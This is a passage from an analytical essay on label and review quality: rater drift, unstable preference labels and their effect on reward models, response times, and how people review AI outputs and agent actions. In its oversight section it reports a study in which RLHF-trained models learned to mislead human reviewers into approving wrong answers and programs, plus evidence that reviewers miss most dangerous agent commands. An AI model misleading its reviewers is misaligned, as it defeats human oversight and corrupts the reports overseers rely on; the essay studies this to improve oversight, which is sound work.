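For yes-or-no labels, bias is the number of wrong acceptances minus the number of wrong rejections, divided by the number of anchors. If the reference labels record only the organiser's preferred standard, the chart shows departures from that standard, which aren't necessarily errors.

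A control chart adds limits that chance alone should rarely cross. Suppose a rater labels 1,000 items a week, including 50 anchors, and normally gets 15% of the anchors wrong, equally often in each direction. The standard error of the weekly bias is √(0.15/50), or about 5.5 percentage points. Limits are often set at three standard errors, here about 16 points either way. With 20 raters, chance would then cause a false alarm about once every 18 weeks. With limits at two standard errors, it would cause nearly one a week.

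Wide limits miss slow drift. A steady bias of 5 points would rarely cross the 16-point limit in any one week, but it would probably cross the limit for a 16-week average, which is only about 4 points. The organiser can also average across raters. With ten raters, the weekly limit falls to about 5 points if their errors are independent, though this detects only drift they share.

The last step is a cross-over because the raters apply their new standard to old items. *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking* describes a similar method in a statewide school test, in which researchers rescored the first year's papers so they could adjust for changes in the raters' severity. If all the items are available before labelling begins, the organiser can shuffle them so that early and late batches should be equally difficult. A trend in the average label then probably comes from the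 raters.

### A harsher rater or worse replies?

Suppose a rater accepts 70% of a chatbot's replies in week 1 and 55% in week 8. The rater may have become harsher, or the replies may have got worse. A model by Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, shows why these labels can't settle the question. For two possible labels, it reduces to:

chance of acceptance = 1/(1 + e^(−1.7(quality − severity)))

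In the model, ratings depend only on the difference between a reply's quality and the rater's severity, so lowering the quality of every reply by one unit has the same effect as raising the rater's severity by one unit. Uto estimates a separate severity for each rater in each period and assumes that it is usually close to that rater's severity in the previous period. This makes the estimates more precise, but they still require a link between periods, such as items that a rater judges in both.

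In week 8, the organiser therefore gives the rater 200 randomly chosen replies from week 1, hidden among the new ones.

| | Week 8: accept | Week 8: reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1: accept | 110 | 30 | 140 |
| Week 1: reject | 14 | 46 | 60 |
| Total | 124 | 76 | 200 |

The rater now accepts 62% of the old replies, down from 70% the first time. The replies haven't changed, so the rater has become stricter, which accounts for about 8 points of the 15-point fall. If the rater applies the same standard to old and new replies, the remaining 7 points, from 62% to 55%, come from the new replies.

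If the rater's standard hadn't changed, the 44 changed labels would split at least as unevenly as 30 to 14 about one time in 40, so the rater has probably become harsher. But the 8-point change has a 95% margin of error of about 6 points, so the true change could be from 2 to 14 points. A sample of 200 replies is therefore too small if the organiser needs a precise correction.

The sample also has to include replies that the rater first rejected, because rechecking only accepted replies will make the rater seem to be getting harsher even when they aren't. If the 44 changes had been purely random, with 22 in each direction, an organiser who rechecked only the 140 accepted replies would still have found 22 new rejections and none of the new acceptances that balanced them.

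### Which labels to redo

The cross-over shows that the rater changed, but not whether the change was an improvement. For questions with a checkable answer, an expert can settle this by checking only the 44 replies whose labels changed, since the other 156 labels were equally accurate both times. If the later label is right for 33 of the 44 and the earlier one for 11, accuracy on the sample rose by 22/200, or 11 percentage points. In that case the rater has learned something, so the organiser should keep the new standard and redo the old labels.

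If the figures are the other way round, the organiser should retrain or rest the rater and redo the labels made since the anchors first showed a problem. If the changes are evenly split and the later labels are no more accurate, the rater is randomly inconsistent. Redoing everything once would only replace one set of noisy labels with another, so it is better to add a second rater and combine the labels.

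When a revised guideline changes one rule, it is often enough to relabel only the items that rule could affect. If the change narrows a category, as with "liking" in the dialogues, the repair is fairly easy because raters can go back to the items that have that label. Broadening a category makes the repair harder because the missing labels belong on items where nobody chose it the first time. The organiser may need to search those items for likely cases, which is easier if every label has a date and a guideline version.

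When there is no correct answer, the organiser has to decide whose standard the labels should represent. A rater who has read thousands of chatbot replies may be tired of a friendly opening that a new user would like. If the chatbot is meant for new users, it may be better to keep the early labels, even if the later ones are more consistent.

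## Collecting preference labels for training AI models

In most preference datasets, a rater judges each comparison only once. A reward model trained on these labels can't distinguish a settled view from an answer the rater would have reversed the next day. The harm depends on whether the reversals are random or tend to favour one kind of reply.

### What unstable labels do to a reward model

Most reward models use the formula from the opening section, known as the Bradley–Terry model, to turn the gap *d* between two replies' scores into the probability that raters will choose the first. Training runs the formula backwards. If a share *q* of the labels favour a reply, the best-fitting gap is:

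*d* = ln(*q*/(1 − *q*))

Suppose 88% of raters prefer reply A to reply B, which corresponds to a gap of 2. Suppose also that each label has a 15% chance of being reversed, which is about how often raters with 74% self-agreement depart from their usual answer. A then gets 77% of the labels (0.88 × 0.85 + 0.12 × 0.15), and the fitted gap falls to about 1.2.

Flips can also be biased toward one response. Suppose A is longer than B, and 15% of the raters who prefer B choose A anyway because it looks more thorough, while nobody makes the opposite mistake. The table shows the effect of both kinds of flip.

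| True gap in favour of A | Fitted gap, random flips | Fitted gap, flips towards A only |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −0.14 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 1.19 | 2.18 |
| 4 | 1.64 | 4.17 |

With enough labels, the better reply still comes out ahead despite random flips. But random flips shrink large gaps more than small ones, and the fitted gap can never exceed 1.73, however strongly raters agree. One-way flips hardly affect large gaps but can reverse small ones. Here they put the longer reply ahead even when it is worse by up to 0.36, and collecting more labels only makes the reward model's wrong ranking more certain.

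Uneven shrinkage matters when a model must weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely large loss. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) argue in *ResponseRank* that choosing between a risky action and a safe one requires knowing how strong a preference is, as well as its direction. Suppose a bold style of answer beats a cautious one by 1 in three cases out of four and loses by 4 in the other, so that it is worse by 0.25 on average. If 15% of the labels are flipped at random, the gaps shrink to 0.67 and 1.64, and the bold style seems better by 0.09.

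Developers often test a reward model by counting how often it gives the higher score to the reply that raters preferred. Random flips preserve the order of the scores, so this test can miss the shrinkage. That may be why *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found that training reward models on unstable labels did not visibly change the standard measures of their quality.

An organiser who knows the rate of random flips can correct for them. With a rate of 15%, an observed share of 76.7% becomes (0.767 − 0.15)/(1 − 2 × 0.15), or 88%, which restores the gap of 2. Reaching the same precision takes about 3.5 times as many labels as it would without flips. If the organiser assumed a rate of 10% instead, the gap would come out at only 1.6. The rate can't be estimated from most datasets because, as Ghafouri and colleagues note, the same person rarely rates the same output twice.

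### Near-duplicates in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for instability in two datasets in which people had rated several similar items. They used text-similarity software to find pairs of similar items, and counted a pair as inconsistent if one person's scores for the two items differed by at least 15 points out of 100.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| What people scored | Chatbot replies | How harmful a request is |
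| Minimum similarity (1 = identical) | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 of 683 (20%) | 240 of 673 (36%) |

PRISM's 20% figure is 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683, but only 65 of those 136 had identical replies. In the other 71, the person had scored two different texts, and a better reply should get a better score. Readers can't turn the 20% into a measure of self-agreement without knowing how many of all 683 pairs had identical replies.

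A robustness check in the appendix makes the PRISM result harder to interpret. It uses the same threshold of 0.9 but finds 43,933 similar pairs, 55% of them inconsistent. The inconsistent share stays between 54% and 55% whether the threshold is 0.6 or 1. If the pairs were repeats of the same judgment, scores should be closer when the matches are closer. The lack of change suggests that many of the pairs were different replies to similar prompts, which raters had good reason to score differently.

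The 673 PluriHarms observations come from seven pairs of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues considered three pairs equivalent. In each of the other four, they expected raters to find one request more harmful, for example because it asked for more graphic detail. More than half of the observations (392) come from these four pairs, in which the two requests should have received different scores. On the three equivalent pairs, 29% of raters' scores differed by more than 15 points, and 17% by more than 30.

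These three pairs are better evidence of instability, although a single researcher decided they were equivalent. Two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives both averaged 6 points, and only 11% of raters gave them scores more than 15 points apart. Two requests for ways to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems averaged 80 and 65, and one rater scored them 100 and 0. If the wording makes no difference to the harm, the 15-point gap between the averages is a bias that more labels won't remove. But one request mentions ignoring alarms and the other mentions maximising power output, so some raters may have thought the second had a more legitimate purpose.

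### What the 44 identical items show

The clearest cases in PRISM are 44 pairs in which one person gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same reply, from the same model, to the same prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 (57%) as non-attitudes, or answers with no opinion behind them. They classed 14 as preferences constructed on the spot, 4 as signs of confusion or inattention, and 1 as a real but unsettled preference.

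The 57% is a share of pairs that the researchers had already selected for inconsistency, so it doesn't mean that 57% of preference labels record no opinion. The researchers acknowledge that they can't estimate how common non-attitudes are among consistent answers.

The researchers also did the coding themselves, partly by asking whether they could imagine anyone having a preference about the content. They classed all 18 generic exchanges, such as greetings and thanks, and 7 of the 8 factual replies as non-attitudes, but none of the other 18 items. This pattern largely follows from the coding rules, though the researchers see it as support for their categories. A rater who scores a polite reply to a thank-you at 100 one day and 50 another may find it perfectly acceptable both times but be unsure what score "acceptable" deserves. That uncertainty might disappear if the rater only had to choose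 between two replies.

When a reply is factual, an unstable rating may reflect doubt about the facts. In one example, a rater gave a correct factual explanation 89 points on one occasion and 15 on another. The rater may have had no opinion, but if they doubted the facts on the second occasion, having time to look them up could have corrected the label. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that deliberation may clarify unsettled preferences and that time pressure encourages shortcuts. Their study can't test either idea, because they analysed existing ratings and did not vary how long raters had.

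### Dropping inconsistent raters

To see whether inconsistency affects what a model would learn, Ghafouri and colleagues split the PluriHarms raters into more and less consistent halves. The more consistent half rated requests 13 points more harmful on average. The researchers report that dropping the less consistent half reversed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests.

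Their measure of inconsistency compares the variance of a rater's scores for different requests on one theme, such as privacy, with that of random groups of the same rater's scores. It doesn't use repeated ratings. Suppose two raters both use the whole scale elsewhere, but one scores five privacy requests 90, 95, 100, 95 and 90, and the other scores them 10, 80, 20, 90 and 30. The first looks more consistent by this measure. But the second may be separating harmless questions about privacy from dangerous ones, and might give the same scores a month later.

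Filtering on this measure could therefore remove raters who make finer distinctions. It would also make the labels stricter, and a chatbot trained on them would probably refuse more requests. Whether that is an improvement depends on which requests are really harmful, and the measure doesn't show that.

It is also hard to see how the 18.6% follows from the simulation in the appendix, which drew panels of five raters. The majority verdict changed on 17 requests when the panels came only from the more consistent half of raters, and on 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. Small panels often disagree even when they come from the same pool. If 60% of raters consider a request harmful, two random panels of five will reach opposite verdicts 43% of the time. The simulation repeated the draws, which should average out some of this variation, but a comparison with panels from a randomly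 chosen half of the raters would show how many verdicts would change by chance.

Ghafouri and colleagues didn't train a reward model on the filtered labels, and they say how well one would perform is an open question. The study gives good reasons to suspect that some preference labels are unstable, but weak evidence about how many are unstable or how much they affect the final model.

### Could a better noise model solve the problem?

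Some noise models give each rater and each item a separate error rate, so that labels from careless raters and labels on greetings count for less. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that these models are not enough, because different kinds of instability need different treatment. For example, a label from someone with no opinion should be left out, while a question that people misunderstand needs rewriting. They also argue that standard noise models are poorly suited to inconsistency that leans towards permissive verdicts.

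The second argument depends on the questionable measure of inconsistency. The first is stronger, but it mainly supports collecting different data. Even an elaborate model can't distinguish raters who waver from raters who disagree with each other unless the same raters label some items more than once. Given such repeated labels, a model could learn that labels on greetings are nearly random and give them almost no weight, which has much the same effect as leaving them out. Both sides therefore need repeated labels.

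A basic check of whether raters agree with themselves would cost little. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that repeats make up 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 budget for 10,000 labels. If the repeats are independent and self-agreement is 74%, the margin of error for the whole dataset is about 4 points. They also suggest using 15 to 20 repeats to assess each rater, but that is too few to decide whom to drop, because even with 20 repeats the margin of error for one person is about 19 points.

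### Response time as a sign of preference strength

Developers can record response times without asking raters to do anything extra. In the drift-diffusion model described earlier, raters decide faster when one option seems much better to them. If a choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1, the model's formulas give:

mean choice/mean decision time = tanh(*va*)/[(*a*/*v*) · tanh(*va*)] = *v*/*a*

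Here *v* is the reward gap and *a* is the rater's caution. If caution is constant, the ratio is proportional to the gap.

Response times help most when preferences are strong, because choices then give little information about how strong the preferences are. With *a* = 1, raters choose A 95% of the time if the gap is 1.5 and 99.8% of the time if it is 3. Twenty labels would hardly be enough to distinguish the two gaps, but the mean decision time falls from 0.60 to 0.33, and the ratio doubles. When preferences are weak, *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* found that response times added little but did no harm.

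Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, analysed the benefit of using response times mathematically for a simple kind of reward model. With choices alone, the error in the estimated rewards can grow exponentially as preferences get stronger, but with response times it grows much more slowly. They also designed a training method that is less sensitive to mistakes in predicting how long raters will take. The table compares their experiments with other tests.

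| Test | Source of the choices and times | Result of adding response times |
|---|---|---|
| *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* | Simulations fitted to three human datasets | Fewer errors in finding a person's best option |
| Sawarni and colleagues | Simulations, including one based on real image pairs | More accurate reward estimates |
| Kaufmann and colleagues, artificial data | Simulations | Same accuracy with 61% to 83% of the data |
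| Sun and colleagues | 42 people choosing between foods | Accuracy for new people up from 63.1% to 70.5% |
| Kaufmann and colleagues, chatbot replies | 227 crowdworkers | No useful gain |

The simulations show that the methods work if people decide as the model assumes. The food experiment is better evidence because the response times came from real people. Sun and colleagues trained a model on some participants and tested it on others, using 16 of each new person's choices as examples. With 4 examples instead of 16, response times raised accuracy by only 2.4 points. In the study's artificial data, adding response times improved predictions for unfamiliar kinds of people but worsened them for familiar kinds, where one model's accuracy fell from 93.6% to 87.8%.

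Only the last of these tests used response times from people comparing chatbot replies. Kaufmann and colleagues assumed only that a rater's faster answers reflect stronger preferences than the same rater's slower ones, and they grouped comparisons by length. Response time still wasn't a useful signal. They suggest this may be because raters also had to say how strong their preference was and justify it.

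Agreement among the four people who judged each comparison worked better as a sign of preference strength. Using it raised the reward model's score on a separate benchmark by 3.0 percentage points and matched the ordinary method's final score with about 30% fewer comparisons. Raters' own statements about whether their preference was slight or clear added only 0.6 points, which could be due to chance. A project that collects one label per comparison would have to pay for more labels to use agreement.

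### Why reading and distraction spoil the signal

Comparing two chatbot replies takes longer than comparing two familiar foods because people have to read the replies first. In Hui and Berberich's relevance experiment, less than 3 of the 24 seconds per judgment came after reading. If a strong preference halved those 3 seconds, the total would fall by only 6%. A text 10% longer would add about 2 seconds, which is more than the time saved.

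Subtracting an estimated reading time would help only partly. Sawarni and colleagues note that the time people need before they start deciding may depend on the text, and raters can form a preference while they are still reading. Distraction also distorts response times, so a rater who stops to answer the phone will seem to have a very weak preference. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* warns that crowdworkers' attention varies and suggests tracking their eye movements to filter out unreliable times.

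Differences between raters can also mislead. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes using response times to recover the average preference of a mixed group, without knowing who gave which label. Suppose half of the raters strongly prefer A (*v* = 3) and the rest mildly prefer B (*v* = −1), all with *a* = 1. A gets only 56% of the labels, but people who choose B take about twice as long, which suggests that their preferences are weaker. This inference holds only if everyone is equally cautious. If the people who chose A were just in a hurry, the method would overestimate the strength of their preferences and give them too much weight.

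Even a reliable measure of preference strength wouldn't show which comparisons would benefit from more time. A rater may be slow because two poems are equally good, or because one reply contains a claim that is hard to check. Extra time is much more likely to help in the second case. Setting a minimum time would also hide some of the differences in response time, since raters who had decided quickly would have to wait.

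### Second looks and extra time

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports how often people repeated their preferences between AI replies. Participants saw two replies to a query side by side and rated which one they would rather receive, on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". In a second session, they preferred the same reply in 68% of 75 repeated comparisons. The rate was 74% when they had first called a reply much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The researchers then used only the "much better" labels to test their models.

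That difference is consistent with weak preferences being less stable, but with so few comparisons, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large about one time in six. The overall figure has a margin of error of about 11 points. If nobody switched to "about the same", 68% self-agreement implies that raters depart from their usual answer 20% of the time. Random flips at that rate would shrink a true gap of 2 to about 1. The test measures stability, and doesn't show whether the second labels were better or whether more time would have made the labels more stable.

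A limited search found no experiment that randomly assigned preference raters more or less time to compare AI responses and measured the effect on their labels. The nearest evidence comes from other kinds of judgment, and it suggests that the effect will depend on how the responses differ.

The reading tests suggest that if one reply contains a factual error, raters will choose better when they have time to find the evidence and know enough to recognise it. If the replies differ only in style, there may be no such evidence to find. If they differ in values, the political surveys suggest that raters who judge again on another day may think of considerations they would miss by spending longer on the first judgment.

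*Aligning to Illusions* recommends, among other ways to make labels more robust, asking raters to state their criteria before they choose. This could help with factual answers, because a rater who has written down "accuracy" is more likely to check it. But analysing reasons seemed to distort judgments in the jam experiment, and stating criteria could do the same with a poem, because raters may choose criteria that are easy to put into words, such as rhyme.

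In the same study, raters failed to notice when researchers had swapped their preferences. Raters who are shown an earlier choice and asked to confirm it may therefore agree even when the record is wrong. It is safer to hide the first label and have them judge the pair again.

The missing experiment would be inexpensive. An organiser could randomly assign raters to work at their own pace or to spend at least a minute on each comparison, and have both groups judge the same pairs again two weeks later. Detecting a rise in self-agreement from 68% to 78% would take about 305 independent repeats in each group, or 1,220 judgments in all. At 50 cents per label, the rate in Ghafouri and colleagues' example, the judgments would cost about $610, though the slower group should probably earn more. Some pairs should include a reply with a known error, so that the experiment also measures accuracy.

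## Reviewing AI outputs and agent actions

A person reviewing an AI output starts with the AI's answer and often an argument for it. Extra time may help the reviewer find a mistake in the argument, but it may also lead them to find more reasons to believe it. Most of the evidence about which happens is indirect, because researchers have usually given all their reviewers the same amount of time.

### Convincing answers under a time limit

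*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) compared how well people could check a model's work before and after RLHF, using models that were small even for 2024. Thirty-five reviewers had 3 minutes to check an answer to a question from the QuALITY reading test. They could see the full text and the model's argument for the answer it had chosen from two options. Ten students had 10 minutes to check a program, and could run it and write their own tests.

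The reading model went through RLHF twice, with a different reward model each time. One reward model was trained on judgments of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. The false positives in the table come from questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Task | False positives, before and after RLHF | All wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
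| Reading, judgments of arguments | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

RLHF barely improved the models' correctness, but reviewers approved more of the models' work. In the first reading setup, reviewers ended up less accurate than chance, so a majority vote among them would probably have been even less accurate.

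Carelessness doesn't explain the change. Reviewers on the reading task used their full 3 minutes both before and after RLHF, and the students reviewing programs spent slightly longer after it (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the time limits left little room for more effort. The students were already using most of their 600 seconds, and nobody can read a QuALITY text carefully in 3 minutes. The experiment therefore shows that RLHF made errors harder to find within those limits. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the review time, so the experiment doesn't show how many errors people would have found in an hour.

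More time would probably have helped more with the reading questions than with the programs, because the deciding evidence was in the text. For the programs, the students mostly relied on a few simple tests, and wrong programs could pass all of them. In one example, the model's program after RLHF passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests but every test the students wrote. A program with that pass rate would pass three randomly chosen tests only about 2% of the time, so the students' tests must have been much easier than average. Another ten minutes of writing similar tests could have made the students more confident without exposing the error.

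Removing the time limit on labeling doesn't prevent the problem either. The people who labeled data for the first reward model for the reading task had no time limit, though they couldn't see the source text. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for correct answers instead of predicted human approval, the models misled reviewers far less often.

### New arguments and more discussion

Reviewers may need an opposing argument more than time. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in experiments with 507 people, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Each person chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar area of science or technology. One pair was about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them. Participants were told not to look anything up.

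Some participants then read a debate in which two copies of an AI model each defended one of the statements. Others questioned a single AI adviser, which defended either the true statement or the false one. Everyone then chose again.

| | Debate (92 people) | Single adviser (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
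| Changed from right to wrong | 4 of 38 (11%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58%, 68% | 57%, 73% |

The adviser changed more minds than the debate did, but people who heard the adviser abandoned right answers about as readily as wrong ones, and their confidence still rose by 16 points. The debate was more useful because people who were wrong changed their answers about three times as often as people who were right. That difference is better evidence that the debate helped than the rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, since accuracy that starts below 50% would move towards 50% even if people changed their answers at random.

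Both groups spent three rounds reading AI arguments, so more time with an AI is not enough to explain the debate's benefit. People were still far from reliable after the debate. The margin of error on the 57.6% is about 10 points, so they may have been no better than chance.

In another condition, 127 people read a debate, answered, and then discussed the question in small groups for 3 to 10 minutes. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after the debate and was 62.2% after the discussion. Six people corrected a wrong answer during the discussion and seven gave up a right one. With so few changes, the study could have missed a gain of a few points. Among the 50 people who began with a false belief about the general topic, accuracy stayed at 48% through the discussion while average confidence rose from 63% to 68%.

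Group members had little to tell each other because they had read about the same subject, few knew much about it and none could check a source. Reviewers who had each examined different evidence would have more to share. An organiser should therefore not treat ten more minutes of discussion and ten minutes of looking things up as the same amount of deliberation.

More confident answers were more often right. Among people who had read a debate, 61.3% of all answers were right, compared with 75.0% of those given with at least 85% confidence, which made up a little over a quarter of the total. Differences in confidence between reviewers can therefore help an organiser choose which verdicts to recheck, even though reviewers as a group may become more confident without becoming more accurate.

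### Twenty minutes of research

Reviewers with access to outside evidence may not use it to find errors. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) paid 106 freelancers to each check GPT-4's answers to 48 two-option questions. The questions covered surgery, contract law, evidence law and the invented language Lojban. For each question, participants gave a probability for each option before seeing the AI's answer, after seeing it, and after about 20 minutes of online research. They knew that the AI was usually but not always right. It was right on 75% of the questions.

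After their research, participants were right 74% of the time, or 73% if they had also received AI-written suggestions about what to investigate. They would have scored 75% by accepting every answer without reading it, which would also have saved the $17.50 that each question cost. Ten other people did the research without seeing the AI's answers and averaged 73%. Two of them scored almost 90%, better than anyone in the main groups, but another scored 50%.

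Doing research made participants more confident in the AI's answer even when the answer was wrong. This also happened in a later wave of the study that offered a $15 bonus for most correct answers. But their confidence rose less when the AI was wrong than when it was right, so the research gave them some useful information.

A reviewer who weighs evidence correctly should on average become less confident in wrong answers. Suppose a reviewer starts out 75% sure of the AI's answer, and that a search supports the answer 80% of the time when it is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong. A supporting result should double the odds from 3 to 6, which raises the reviewer's confidence to 86%. An opposing result should reduce the odds to 1, or 50%. When the AI is wrong, the reviewer's average confidence after the search should be:

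0.4 × 86% + 0.6 × 50% = 64%

That is 11 points lower than at the start. The participants' confidence rose, which suggests that they gave supporting evidence too much weight or looked for more of it. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have become more confident whenever they confirmed any of the AI's claims. For example, a wrong legal answer can describe the case correctly, quote the right rule and then misapply it. Someone who checks the facts and the quotation will find that both are correct, but neither shows that the conclusion is right.

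Other explanations are possible. The AI was wrong on only about 12 of the 48 questions, and search results for some of those may have misled even careful readers. No comparison group saw the AI's answer and waited 20 minutes without doing research, so part of the rise in confidence may have come from answering again. Recchia and colleagues call for experiments on whether more time helps or harms reviewers whose first belief is wrong.

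Their other study suggests a way to make the time more useful. 192 people spent a median of about 7 minutes per question talking to an AI model, with no outside sources. Half first read AI-written arguments for both options. They were more accurate than the others when the model's answer was wrong, though not significantly more accurate overall. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but it fits the debate result, since both times reviewers saw arguments against the answer they were inclined to accept. Reviewers could also do their own research before they see the AI's answer, so that it can't influence what they look for.

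### Checking what an agent did

Someone reviewing an AI agent's completed task may have to check dozens of steps as well as the final answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this kind of review, each with 12 people, using an agent that browses the web.

In the initial study, participants ran the agent themselves and could correct it as it worked. One task was to find out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong result. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a youth pass and estimated it. Only three of those participants noticed, and none of them worked out the right answer.

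In the next study, people were shown tasks an agent had completed and asked whether its answer was correct. The study tested three ways of summarising the agent's work. The table covers only cases where the agent's answer was wrong.

| Summary | Errors found | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 9 of 23 (39%) | 427 s |
| Text with links to evidence | 12 of 23 (52%) | 294 s |
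| List of requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 542 s |

People with the flowchart took over two minutes longer than people with the linked text, but found fewer errors. The three formats used different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Participants' explanations suggest how people can spend longer reviewing without catching more errors. Several accepted a wrong answer because the agent had followed a reasonable process. For example, an agent can search the right website and still copy the wrong price from it.

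The final study tested a new interface built around the list of requirements and assumptions. Participants found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster with it than with the old interface. Their accuracy improved by only 0.18 standard deviations, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues don't consider meaningful, though 12 people are too few to rule out a moderate gain. When participants missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right than they were with the old interface. A team could use the time saved to check more outputs, but it would be harder to know which approvals needed a second opinion.

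Reviewers also choose how thorough to be. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly use coding agents. They found that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and that some treat passing tests as a guarantee that code is correct. The students in Wen and colleagues' experiment relied on tests too. Most of the developers interviewed worked at the same large company, so habits elsewhere may differ. But if people stop checking once the tests pass, a longer review period will change little unless they are also required to check something besides the tests.

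### Do reviewers agree about agent actions?

Reviewers can agree on nearly every action while applying different standards. In *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when AI agents should ask before acting, two reviewers from the researchers' own lab judged the same 200 agent actions.

| Question | Same verdict | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 98.5% | 0.79 |
| Correctness | 95.5% | 0.17 |

As with the rare hateful posts described earlier, kappa is low for correctness because one label dominates. The first reviewer marked 197 actions correct and 3 uncertain, while the second marked 192 correct and 8 incorrect, so chance alone would produce 94.6% agreement. Of the 8 actions the second reviewer called incorrect, the first called 6 correct and was uncertain about 2. The reviewers disagreed about how to judge an agent that takes a different action from the one the task called for, such as a safer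 one. More time wouldn't necessarily resolve that disagreement, but a written rule might.

Agreement can be lower on difficult actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.52, usually considered moderate agreement, for 125 coding-agent actions, most of them chosen to be hard to classify. The three "reviewers" were AI models playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict person, so the figure does not measure human agreement. It does illustrate how differences in risk tolerance can produce disagreement, since the pragmatic persona called 87 of the actions safe and the cautious one only 45. If human reviewers differ in the same way, each could be perfectly consistent from week to week and still disagree with the others.

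### Approving one command after another

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

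A high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading. If 97% of the commands were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. Measuring self-agreement wouldn't detect unread approvals either, because someone who approved a random 97% of commands without reading them would give the same verdict 94% of the time on a second review.

A better test is to include commands known to be dangerous and count how many of them people block. The software blog Hyrax reports such a test, which compared human testers with the automatic classifier behind Anthropic's new default. The testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 89%. Anthropic had a commercial reason to show that fewer interruptions are safe, and a full comparison also has to count the harmless commands that each side blocks. But 13.6% is a very poor result for the testers, however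 good the classifier is.

If people review real commands as badly as this, their approval means little. Suppose 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous, and reviewers approve 97% of all commands but block 13.6% of the dangerous ones. Among approved commands, the dangerous share would be:

0.001 × 0.864/0.97 = 0.00089

The review would have reduced the risk from 1 in 1,000 to about 0.9 in 1,000.

The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The drop looks like fatigue, although people who got through 50 requests may have been quicker to approve from the start. But fatigue can't be the main problem, because the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even when fresh. Frequent breaks might at best have kept the share they blocked at about 17%.

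Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before it starts work. They may reject a plan because they want something different, not because it is unsafe, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 3% of commands they refuse. Still, the difference suggests that the same people read more carefully when a request is rare and easy to understand. Giving reviewers fewer decisions and more time for each may therefore work better than adding a few seconds to every request.

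Turan simulated this trade-off. In one version, a reviewer catches every dangerous action for the first 25 reviews, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. In that version, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the system sent the reviewer every action, compared with 42% when it sent only the 64% that seemed riskiest. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumption about fatigue and is not a finding about people. The assumption that a fresh reviewer catches everything looks far too optimistic compared with the testers' 17%.

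Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and adding deliberate pauses at important decisions. They base these recommendations on research on other kinds of automation and don't test them on agents. They also warn that developers may train new models on tired reviewers' decisions, creating a feedback loop. As with any forced delay, reviewers may simply wait out the pause, so a trial of pauses would have to count the dangerous commands that reviewers block.

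### When experts judge research proposals

Some oversight requires judging work whose value nobody can check for months or years. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to compare research proposals by scoring them, discussing their disagreements and then revising their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals, with estimated human agreement of 77%.

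That figure doesn't describe quick, independent judgments of ordinary proposals. Baig and colleagues kept only labels in which researchers had reported strong confidence, which probably excluded many proposals that were hard to judge. Discussion could also have raised agreement, either because someone pointed out an overlooked flaw or because people deferred to a confident colleague. Carro and colleagues could tell whether discussion made people more accurate because the statements being judged were true or false, but judgments of the proposals can't be checked this way, at least until someone carries out the research.

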